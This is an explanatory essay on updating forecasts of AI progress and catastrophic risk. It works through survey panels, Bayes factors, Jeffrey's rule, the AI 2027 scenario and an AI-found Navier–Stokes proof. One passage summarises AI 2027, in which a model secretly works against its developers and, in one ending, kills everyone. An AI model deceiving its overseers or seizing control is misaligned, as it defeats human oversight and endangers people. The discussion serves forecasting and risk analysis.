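Bouchard also objected, in a comment on titotal's post, that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. The median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to count that outcome as slow, so the 28% covers everything from stagnation to robots that unload dishwashers. FRI's original summary nevertheless described slow progress as a plateau near current capabilities.

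None of this affects forecasts that take a scenario as given. LEAP has since asked panellists to forecast catastrophes, health and growth under each scenario in turn. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if progress by 2030 is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Readers can combine such forecasts with their own probabilities for the scenarios.

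### Growth and work with rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask for probabilities. The researchers, from FRI, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, used the same three scenarios and asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. The 14% and LEAP's 23% come from different questions, so the gap doesn't show that economists are more sceptical.

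Participants then forecast the US economy, overall and under each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–49 and for labour force participation in 2050. Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| | Growth, overall | Growth, if rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
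| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists expected some effects by the start of 2030. If AI progress is rapid, they expected economic growth of 3.3% a year in 2025–29, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast, and labor force participation of 59.3% at the start of 2030, compared with 61.0%.

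The "overall" columns are not forecasts for a world without rapid progress, because they already include a 14% chance of it (for economists). For that comparison we need the other branches. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the economists' growth forecasts for 2050 as 2.0% if progress is slow and 2.8% if it is moderate. Weighting the three scenarios gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6%

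which is close to the 2.5% they gave directly. (It needn't match exactly, since the probabilities are averages and the growth forecasts are medians.) This explains something that might look odd: economists give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress but forecast growth only slightly above its recent level. They don't think even moderate progress would raise growth much. Their most common reason was that technologies such as electricity and the personal computer took decades to spread. Some also expected an ageing population, trade wars, or shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back.

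A forecaster can use these branches to revise the scenario weights without re-estimating growth under each scenario. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some surprising capability had a 10% chance of appearing this year if progress is slow, 30% if it is moderate and 60% if it is rapid. If it appears, we multiply each scenario's probability by the matching number and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The economists' 39%, 47% and 14% become about 15%, 53% and 32%. The chance of rapid progress more than doubles, but their growth forecast for 2050 rises only from 2.6% to 2.9%. This assumes that the surprise doesn't change our estimate of how each scenario would affect the economy.

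Forecasters can disagree about how likely a scenario is or about what would happen in it. Two forecasters who both expect 8% growth with rapid AI progress and 2% without it will still forecast 4.4% and 2.6% overall if one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Another pair might agree on the chance of rapid progress but expect different growth from it. Karger and colleagues divided the variation in long-run forecasts between these two sources and found that most of it came from beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI. Most of the disagreement about growth would therefore remain even if everyone agreed that progress was rapid. The median economist's own range for growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%.

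The study also estimates that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. The researchers took the difference between labour force participation under rapid progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%) and applied it to an adult population of about 270 million, so the figure strictly counts people who leave the labour force. They also warn that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to AI alone. The same caution applies to any comparison between two branches. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. It closed in February 2026, so the scenario probabilities in particular may already be out of date.

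### AI 2027 branches on a decision

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027. When researchers find signs that the company's best model is working against them, a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the model, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts the model, brings in outside experts and builds safer systems, and humans survive with a small group in control.

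The story is full of dated signs, but it lacks other things that a tree needs, such as probabilities for its two endings and a branch for a world in which AI research isn't automated by 2027. The 2027 date was also less of a commitment than many readers assumed. In a note from November 2025, quoted in the newsletter *AI Forecasting*, the authors say that 2027 was the single most likely year when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 14% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030, 7% to 2031 and the rest to later years, then 2027 is the most likely year, even though it has only a 14% chance and the median is 2031.

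Because the endings depend on a decision, news about capabilities is little help in judging which of them is more likely. It mainly helps in estimating how soon the decision will come. A forecaster who wants to use news about both capabilities and the decision in one tree can split first on capability and then on the decision. In the running example, there is a 20% chance that AI takes over most AI research by 2030, and if it does, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. Suppose that in this case there is also a one-in-three chance that the leading developer slows down.

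| Path | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over research, developer races on | 13.3% | 20% |
| AI takes over research, developer slows down | 6.7% | 5% |
| AI does not take over research | 80% | 2.5% |

The first two rows average to 15%, as they should, and the whole table to 5%. Once AI has taken over research, the forecast would fall from 15% to 5% if the developer slowed down and rise to 20% if it decided to race on. Someone who tracked only capabilities would miss this later change.

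### Measuring the pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what had happened. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. The aggregate was about 65% in February 2026. In July, they revised it to about 75% based on a preliminary analysis of more data. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

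The components differ widely. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of other forecasters, who made similar mistakes. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, when the real figure was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

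The aggregate also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gives 65% for February. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, though they consider that a worse measure. One component also depends on which version of their forecast is used for comparison. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 104% of the pace in a corrected version of their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

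In the story, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation for 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjusted the 65% estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

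The rise from 65% to 75% could come from late data about 2025, which would mean that progress had been faster than first estimated. But if the February figure covers the nine months to December 2025 and the July figure covers the fifteen months to June 2026, then progress in the first half of 2026 ran at about 90% of the story's pace, which would be a notable acceleration. The short July update doesn't settle which reading is right.

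Even an exact figure would be only modest evidence about which branch the world is on. The distinctive claim in *AI 2027* is that AI will speed up its own development, and most of that speed-up comes later than the predictions graded so far. A world where progress levels off in 2028 could have looked much the same in 2025. If a pace of 65–75% had a 30% chance of appearing in worlds where coding is fully automated by 2030, and a 25% chance in other worlds, the Bayes factor would be 1.2. A pace of 10% would have been much stronger evidence against early automation. Both endings share the same story up to the committee's decision, so the pace isn't evidence for one over the other.

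A single well-chosen sign may be more informative than the average, provided that forecasters say beforehand what they expect in each scenario. In April 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The testing organisation METR had put this at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress was clearly faster than the panel expected, but the 3.4 hours was an overall forecast. We would need the panel's forecast for each scenario to know how far the result should shift weight from slow progress to rapid.

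## Establishing what happened and how surprising it was

A forecaster who hears that an event on the tree has happened should first write down what is known and compare it with the matching branch's resolution criteria. They should then find the probability they held just before the news, and ask whether they would have heard anything if the event had not happened. Only after these checks should they read the new risk off the branch, because a forecaster who starts by deciding how worried to be will tend to interpret the criteria to fit that decision.

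The note of what is known should separate what others can check from what rests on one party's word. On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Quanta Magazine reported that a computer had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs step by step. OpenAI itself said that the agents needed 88 hours and saw nobody else's work. A forecaster who only wants to know whether AI can produce such a proof needs just the report of the Lean check, but one who wants to know how fast and how independently AI can work also needs OpenAI's claims, and should be less confident in them.

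### A restriction that did not count

In LEAP's ninth wave, experts and superforecasters estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave it a 50% chance by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

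The earlier probability is unusually easy to recover because the forecasts were two days old and nobody could have adjusted them in hindsight. One of the three governments named in the question's criteria had restricted advanced AI systems, but the criteria concerned *initial* release and Anthropic had already released both models. FRI therefore ruled that the directive did not resolve the question.

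For scoring, the answer is still "no", but a forecaster should update anyway, because the directive is evidence about the things that would lead to a "yes". The panellists discussed these in their written reasons. Those who expected an early restriction thought that dangerous capabilities had already arrived, since Anthropic had chosen to withhold its Mythos model. They expected the EU to act first, under powers it would gain in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a product, not whether a company may publish it.

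The directive is strong evidence against the argument from voluntary restraint, because the government stepped in even though Anthropic had been limiting access to Mythos since April. But it is consistent with the argument that governments act after release. So the forecaster should become more confident that a government is willing to restrict a model, but not that it will do so before launch.

Splitting the forecast in two makes this easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panellist had reached 50% by giving an 80% chance that one of the three governments would restrict some advanced model by 2030, and a 62.5% chance that, if so, at least one restriction would come before the model's release. The first part has now happened:

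before: 0.80 × 62.5% = 50%

after: 1.00 × 62.5% = 62.5%

If the panellist also decides that the government is making a habit of acting after release, and lowers the second number to 55%, the forecast rises only to 55%.

Later events support the smaller increase. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies, and that by 1 July Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide. A government that backs down within three weeks may hesitate to block a launch. But officials who choose which companies may use one model are close to deciding when the next may be released. A forecast in the high fifties seems reasonable. FRI said it would watch whether the government's actions over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and related models met the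 criteria, so a qualifying restriction could have followed quickly.

Near matches can also mislead a forecaster who notices only those that support one conclusion. Anyone who counts the June directive as partial evidence for restriction should also count the July reversal, and any case where a government examines a worrying model and does nothing, as partial evidence against it.

### A proof that came early

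In LEAP's question about the Millennium problems, by contrast, the event that forecasters had in mind did happen, and much sooner than most of them expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median expert forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

The criteria, which Tetlock and Karger print in full, require "credible reports by CMI", the Clay Mathematics Institute, that AI has found a solution or that people have found one with substantial AI assistance. They don't mention the prize, so a plain statement from the institute might be enough, years before it could award any money. That makes Mayland's near-zero forecast for 2027 a little riskier than it looked. The institute has been careful so far. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), from 11 September,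 describes the problem as having "apparently been settled", and Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, still refers to "claims". FRI would have to judge whether such wording meets its criteria.

If FRI waits for the formal process, even the 2030 question could resolve "no". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a two-year wait after publication before the institute decides whether to appoint a committee, and it sets no deadline for that committee. The Poincaré conjecture, the only prize problem solved earlier, took about seven years to go from publication to award. A panellist might now give an 85% chance that a journal publishes the proof by the end of 2028 and, if one does, a 70% chance that the institute recognises it by the end of 2030. The resulting forecast for the 2030 question is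 about 60%, even though AI has already done what the question was meant to detect.

According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system settled the two that amount to a disproof. It doesn't matter that this would be a disproof rather than a proof, because the institute's rules provide for evaluating an answer to this problem in either direction.

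The next check is to recover the earlier probability. A dated, written forecast is much better than memory, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. The LEAP forecasts are dated, but it isn't obvious whether they are for a proof or for the Clay Institute's verdict on one. Many panellists with low forecasts pointed out that the institute's two-year wait made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. But the median expert's 10% for the end of 2027 is best read as a forecast of the proof itself. A verdict by then would have required a journal to publish an AI-assisted proof within about three months of the survey, and nobody would give that a 10% chance.

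### Measuring the surprise

If a forecaster gave an event the probability p, its surprise in bits is

log₂(1/p)

An event with a 50% chance carries 1 bit of surprise. Each further bit halves the probability, so 3 bits is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads three times in a row. The median expert gave the Navier–Stokes proof a 20% chance for 2030, so by that forecast it carries log₂(1/0.20), or 2.3 bits.

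That is too low, because the 20% covered more than five years and the proof arrived in the first of them. Most of the futures that made up the 20% were ones in which the solution came later. To allow for this, we need the probability that the forecast implied for a solution *by 8 September 2026*. Spreading the 10% for 2027 evenly over the 837 days from the end of the survey to the end of 2027 gives the first 358 days about 4.3%. The surprise is then log₂(1/0.043), or 4.5 bits. It has two parts:

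log₂(1/0.20) + log₂(0.20/0.043) = 2.3 + 2.2 = 4.5

Part of the surprise is that a solution came by 2030 at all, and the rest is that it came so early in that period. The early date roughly doubled the total surprise.

Experts differed a good deal, and so should their surprise.

| Expert forecast | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | Surprise from the 2030 figure | Implied chance by 8 September 2026 | Surprise at the actual date |
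|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 3% | 10% | 3.3 bits | 1.3% | 6.3 bits |
| Median | 10% | 20% | 2.3 bits | 4.3% | 4.5 bits |
| Upper quartile | 20% | 50% | 1.0 bit | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

These figures are estimates. Forecasters who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year less than an even share of the probability, which would make the proof even more surprising. However, some of the lowest forecasts probably reflected the two-year wait, and for those the calculation exaggerates the surprise. For example, it would give a misleading 6.9 bits for Mayland's 2% for 2027.

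The LEAP forecasts were also a year old by then, and surprise should be measured against the forecast held just before the event. Top forecasters gave a 5% chance in the summer of 2026, which makes the result 4.3 bits of surprise, so a further year of progress in AI mathematics had hardly prepared them. People with access to the model were surprised too. According to The Pioneer, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The 14 people who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) were more optimistic, giving a 39% chance of a solution before 2030, although their question required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.

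How surprising an event is depends on how the forecaster describes it. The chance of a proof on exactly 8 September was tiny, but so was the chance of one on any other day, and including the 10,000 agents and the 88 hours in the description would make it smaller still. The fair description is the wording of the question people answered beforehand, with "by this date" rather than "on this date".

A single large surprise doesn't show that someone forecasts badly. A forecaster who gives a 4% chance to each of 25 unrelated events should expect one of them to happen on average, and has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. The 4% will seem foolish if the forecaster looks only at the event that happened. Frequent surprises of this size are more worrying. A surprise's effect on a forecast of catastrophe depends on the Bayes factor, however large the surprise.

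### Would we have heard otherwise?

Forecasters hear news because someone thought it was worth announcing. OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, says it set its model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other important ones, and it announced that the model had solved one. If the model had solved none, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention the attempt. Other companies may have tried and failed without telling anyone.

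The proof is valid however many other attempts failed, but the number of failures matters to a forecaster who wants to know how capable the model is. Suppose the model is either strong, with a 20% chance of solving any given Millennium problem, or weak, with a 5% chance. The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the record of attempts the forecaster takes into account.

| What the forecaster takes into account | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Bayes factor |
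|---|---|---|---|
| The model tried one problem and solved it | 20% | 5% | 4.0 |
| It tried six and solved at least one | 74% | 26% | 2.8 |
| It tried six and solved exactly one | 39% | 23% | 1.7 |

Someone who heard only about the success would give it more than twice the weight that the full record justifies. The calculation wrongly assumes that the six problems are equally hard and that success on one is independent of success on the others, so it shows the direction of the correction better than its size. The record also covers only one model in one week. The Riemann hypothesis was among the problems that OpenAI's model tried in September, and AI helped to prove it in November.

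Public reports are better evidence about some kinds of event than others. A lack of reports is good evidence that no government has formally banned a model's release, but not that no government has quietly asked a company to delay a release. If companies mostly report the safety incidents that outsiders would have discovered anyway, a rise in reported incidents may only mean that more outsiders are looking.

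### When the facts stay uncertain

Sometimes the forecaster does all of this and still isn't sure the event happened. In the running example, E is AI taking over most AI research by 2030, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if E happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. Suppose a leading company says in 2029 that AI now does most of its research. Outsiders can't inspect the work, and nobody knows how much of its rivals' research is done by AI. After weighing the evidence, the forecaster is 70% confident that E has happened.

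The forecaster should then take a weighted average of the two branches:

0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 2.5% = 11.25%

This is *Jeffrey's rule*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It is the law of total probability with new weights on the branches. At 100% confidence that E happened, it gives the usual 15%. At 20% confidence, which was the forecaster's original probability for E, it gives the original 5%. The rule also avoids the common mistakes of treating a probable event as certain and ignoring it until someone confirms it.

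The 70% has to be the forecaster's confidence that E happened after accounting for how likely E was beforehand, not the reliability of the source. Suppose a source would report E 70% of the time if E had happened and 30% of the time if it had not. A report from that source has a Bayes factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which raises the probability of E from 20% to only 37% and the risk to about 7.1%. To reach 70%, the forecaster needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 9.3.

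Jeffrey's rule also assumes that the report changes only the probability of E and leaves the 15% and the 2.5% as they were. That assumption can be wrong. For example, if the facts are unclear because the company has shut out independent inspectors, the secrecy may itself be a reason to raise both numbers.

The rule also doesn't apply to every kind of doubt. Everyone knew what the government had done in the June directive, and FRI had said that it didn't count, so there was no uncertainty to average over. The forecaster had to work out what a *different* event implied. With the Navier–Stokes proof, the remaining doubt is about how FRI will apply its criteria. That doubt should affect a forecast of how the question resolves but not a forecast of catastrophe, because FRI's ruling won't change what AI can do.

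### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second newspaper and then a third report the company's statement. If the forecaster treats each report as new evidence with a Bayes factor of 9.3, confidence in E rises from 70% to 96% and then to 99.5%, and the estimated risk rises from 11.25% to nearly 15%. But if both newspapers are repeating the same press release, they would have printed the same story whether or not the statement was true, so their reports have a Bayes factor of 1 and the risk should stay at 11.25%. The forecaster can weigh any further report by estimating how likely it would have been if the first one were false.

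Quanta Magazine and The Pioneer both reported that OpenAI had used up to 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes proof, but the number came from OpenAI, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. The Lean check added evidence that more articles could not, because it tested the proof directly. A statement from the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster did too, because he had his own knowledge of what happened before the announcement.

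Buckmaster's statement also shows that two events can be connected even when each is real. Willison recounts that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Rumours spread, and OpenAI says they prompted its own effort on 1 September. It says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. However, OpenAI accepts that its models may have become better partly through records of the pair's work with its tools, stripped of identifying details.

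A forecaster who counts the pair's work and OpenAI's proof as independent signs of rapid progress is therefore counting some of the evidence twice, because their timing had a common cause even if the mathematics was separate. Willison suggests that just knowing an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to start a search costing millions of dollars. If so, breakthroughs will tend to arrive in clusters, and three in a month will be weaker evidence of rapid progress than three unconnected ones.

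Evidence can also be counted twice over time. Suppose that, before E happens, a series of smaller signs raises the forecaster's probability of E from 20% to 60%. If those signs matter only because they make E more likely, the estimated risk should already have risen:

0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 10%

When E then happens, the risk rises from 10% to 15%. A forecaster who forgets the earlier revision and multiplies the current odds by the original Bayes factor of 3.35 will get 27%. That factor was right when the risk was 5%, but the current odds already take the signs into account, so the remaining factor is only about 1.6.

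There were early signs of the Navier–Stokes result too. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of the panellists' reasons, those with high forecasts often cited this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly dismissed it or did not mention it. The first group had therefore already made part of the update by September 2026. How much of the update remains depends on how far the forecaster's own probability had moved before the event, not on whether the warning was public. A panellist who still gave 3% for 2027 had nearly all of it left to make.

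## From a capability jump to forecasts of risk

The Navier–Stokes proof harmed nobody, so it can affect a forecast of catastrophe only by changing how fast the forecaster thinks AI is progressing. The forecaster therefore first revises the probability of each scenario, then averages the risks across scenarios, weighted by the new probabilities, as in Jeffrey's rule.

A forecaster can reasonably leave their estimates of the risk within each scenario unchanged after a proof about fluids, but not after a capability that is dangerous in itself. If an AI system learned to break into well-defended computer networks, the forecaster might also raise those estimates.

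### The risk in each scenario

LEAP's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, provides the risks. Panellists forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would now mean over 800 million deaths, which is still far short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these median expert forecasts:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
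|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The forecasts suggest that the panel expects rapid progress to add danger, and that the increase in AI risk from 2% to 10% is not just relabelling. If AI becomes part of everything, a war or pandemic that would have happened anyway might count as an AI catastrophe, and some panellists did argue that a catastrophe without AI is becoming hard to imagine. But if relabelling explained the increase, the risk from other causes should fall as the AI risk rises, and it seems to stay at about 5%. With rapid progress, the median forecast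 for a catastrophe from any cause is 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, so AI's 2% implies a total of a little under 7%, which again leaves about 5%. Subtracting medians is a crude method, so these figures are only approximate.

### Carrying the news through

We also need a starting probability for rapid progress. LEAP's 23% can serve as an illustration, although it is really a forecast of how many panellists will choose that scenario. For simplicity, we can give the other 77% the risk that goes with slow progress:

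before: 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% = 3.84%

Suppose the forecaster thought that something like the Navier–Stokes proof had a 12% chance of appearing in 2026 if progress is rapid, and a 3% chance otherwise. These average to about 5%, which is what top forecasters gave in the summer. The proof is four times likelier with rapid progress, so it multiplies the odds of rapid progress by four, from 0.30 to 1.19. That is a probability of about 54%, and the risk becomes

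after: 0.544 × 10% + 0.456 × 2% ≈ 6.4%

The probability of rapid progress has risen by 31 percentage points, but the risk of catastrophe has risen by only 2.5. With two scenarios, the change in risk equals the change in the probability of rapid progress multiplied by the difference between the risks in the two scenarios, which here is 8 points. Even if this forecaster were certain that progress was rapid, their estimate of the risk would rise only to 10%.

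The evidence also becomes weaker in the odds form. Of the futures that end in catastrophe, 60% have rapid progress (2.3 of the 3.84 points). Of the futures that don't, 21.5% have it. The chance of seeing the proof in each group is therefore

with catastrophe: 0.60 × 12% + 0.40 × 3% = 8.4%

without catastrophe: 0.215 × 12% + 0.785 × 3% = 4.9%

The Bayes factor for catastrophe is 8.4/4.9, or about 1.7, compared with 4 for rapid progress. It is smaller because many futures with rapid progress avoid catastrophe and some with slow progress don't. If news affects the risk only by changing the probabilities of the scenarios, its Bayes factor for catastrophe can't exceed its Bayes factor for rapid progress. So a result that shocked almost everyone can be fairly strong evidence of rapid progress but rather weak evidence of catastrophe.

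The size of the update also depends on how likely the forecaster already thought rapid progress was. Someone who gave it a 90% chance would move to 97%, and their estimate of the risk would rise only from 9.2% to 9.8%. A worried forecaster who barely reacts to a breakthrough may therefore have expected it.

The same news raises the near-term forecast by a larger proportion than the long-term one. The forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 doubles, from 0.29% to 0.58%, while the probability by 2100 rises by about two-thirds. This is because the panel's 2030 risk is more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, while its 2100 risk is five times as high.

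Treating moderate progress as slow exaggerates the update. Suppose we use LEAP's 28% for slow progress and the remaining 49% for moderate, and invent a 5% risk for the moderate scenario. The starting risk is then 5.3%. If the proof is twice as likely with moderate progress as with slow, and four times as likely with rapid, the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress become 13%, 45% and 42%. The risk rises to 6.7%, an increase of 1.4 points instead of 2.5. The increase is smaller because the proof also favors moderate progress over slow, so the probability of rapid progress rises less.

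The second step works for any outcome that forecasters have estimated scenario by scenario, including good ones. In LEAP's tenth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. With the two-scenario weights, the proof would lower the forecast from about 1.39 million deaths to 1.02 million. It would also raise the forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 from about $52 billion to $59 billion, using the ninth wave's medians of $46 billion for slow progress and $70 billion for rapid progress. These combined forecasts are approximate because they average medians. A forecaster who updates only the risk of catastrophe will get a one-sided picture of what rapid progress would bring.

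### Judging the pace from one surprise

The first step is usually the harder one, because nobody publishes the chance of each possible breakthrough under each scenario. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example of how a researcher does it. The researcher had expected AI to progress a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but revised this view because of the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI could complete with a 50% success rate. On tasks whose results are easy to check, that length seemed to be around 20 times longer than on METR's test suite, while the researcher had expected a factor of about four.

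The researcher concluded that AI was closer to later milestones than it had seemed, and that progress in the rest of 2026 would also be faster because more useful AI speeds up AI research. Both conclusions can follow from one observation, but if faster progress does then appear, the updated forecast will already have partly accounted for it.

The researcher was wrong about a specific kind of task, one with easily checked results, which AI can most readily practise. LEAP's rapid scenario also requires prize-winning novels and capable household robots, so how much a jump on such tasks raises the scenario's probability is a separate judgement. A forecaster who skips that judgement will tend to assume that a jump in one ability means a jump in all of them.

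### Medians are not one person's beliefs

The 3.84% above combines median answers to different questions. There may be no expert who gave all three of those answers (23%, 2% and 10%), and the risk they imply can differ from the median of the experts' own overall risk forecasts. The invented forecasters below have the same three medians.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk before | Overall risk after |
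|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 2% | 3% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Ben | 23% | 0.1% | 10% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Carla | 60% | 5% | 40% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| From the medians | 23% | 2% | 10% | 3.8% | 6.4% |

All three agree that the news is four times as likely under rapid progress. Ana's risk estimate hardly changes, because she thinks rapid progress is not much more dangerous than slow progress, while Ben's more than doubles. The median of their overall risks rises from 2.4% to 5.5%. None of the three holds the forecast in the last row. Someone using LEAP's numbers should treat them as a rough guide to what informed people think about each branch, and substitute their own probabilities where they have them. An organisation running a panel can do better by calculating each respondent's update before taking the median, as FRI did when it estimated AI's share of catastrophic risk.

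Even one person's answers may not fit together. Karger and colleagues asked economists for the range of outcomes they expected overall, the range they expected with rapid progress, and the probability of rapid progress. Together, these answers imply what each economist must believe about the other two scenarios combined. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists gave answers that no beliefs about those scenarios could satisfy, at least with the curves the researchers fitted. Members of the public usually did worse and superforecasters better. Forecasters would do well to run this check on their own trees before any news arrives, because afterwards they may be tempted to fix an inconsistency in whichever direction the news seems to point.

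### Which link do people disagree about?

A capability jump will bring two forecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk closer together only if they disagree about capabilities. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and FRI asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate and, separately, what would follow if it did.

The survey defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which AI advances as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. It defined progress as growth in *effective compute*, which combines more computing power with better algorithms. This growth is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. For example, if a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective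 compute has grown fourfold. This is hard to measure when the two models are very different, so the question relied on a hypothetical panel of experts to compare the models' economic value.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought it was more likely to come from improvements made after a model's initial training than from a faster build-up of computing power. They then forecast the chance of the same acceleration if, by 2027, AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. With that assumption, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, and the gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

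Nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts' 20.5% may mean that they already expected AI to manage such projects, but they would have had to be very confident. By the law of total probability, someone who gives acceleration a 20% chance overall, 20.5% with the ability and 10% without it must be about 95% sure that the ability will arrive. With eight experts, the medians may simply come from different people. A superforecaster who gave acceleration an 8% chance overall and 18% with the ability could give the ability at most a 44% chance of arriving, so its arrival would be substantial new information for them.

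By contrast, neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many already expected this to happen by 2027, and one participant pointed out that the benchmark barely tests novelty or open-ended planning. Even a high score should therefore change these forecasts very little.

The groups also forecast four extreme outcomes, which involved disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they supposed that progress accelerated threefold or tenfold, but they remained far apart. If a 20% forecast and a 0.4% forecast both double, the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 39.

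In this small sample, people largely agreed about whether AI would speed up its own development, assuming a demanding enough test result. They disagreed mainly about how faster AI development would affect the world. News of several capability advances could therefore bring their forecasts of AI development closer together while barely narrowing their disagreement about the risk of catastrophe. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an even wider initial gap, with forecasts of 20% and 0.12% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

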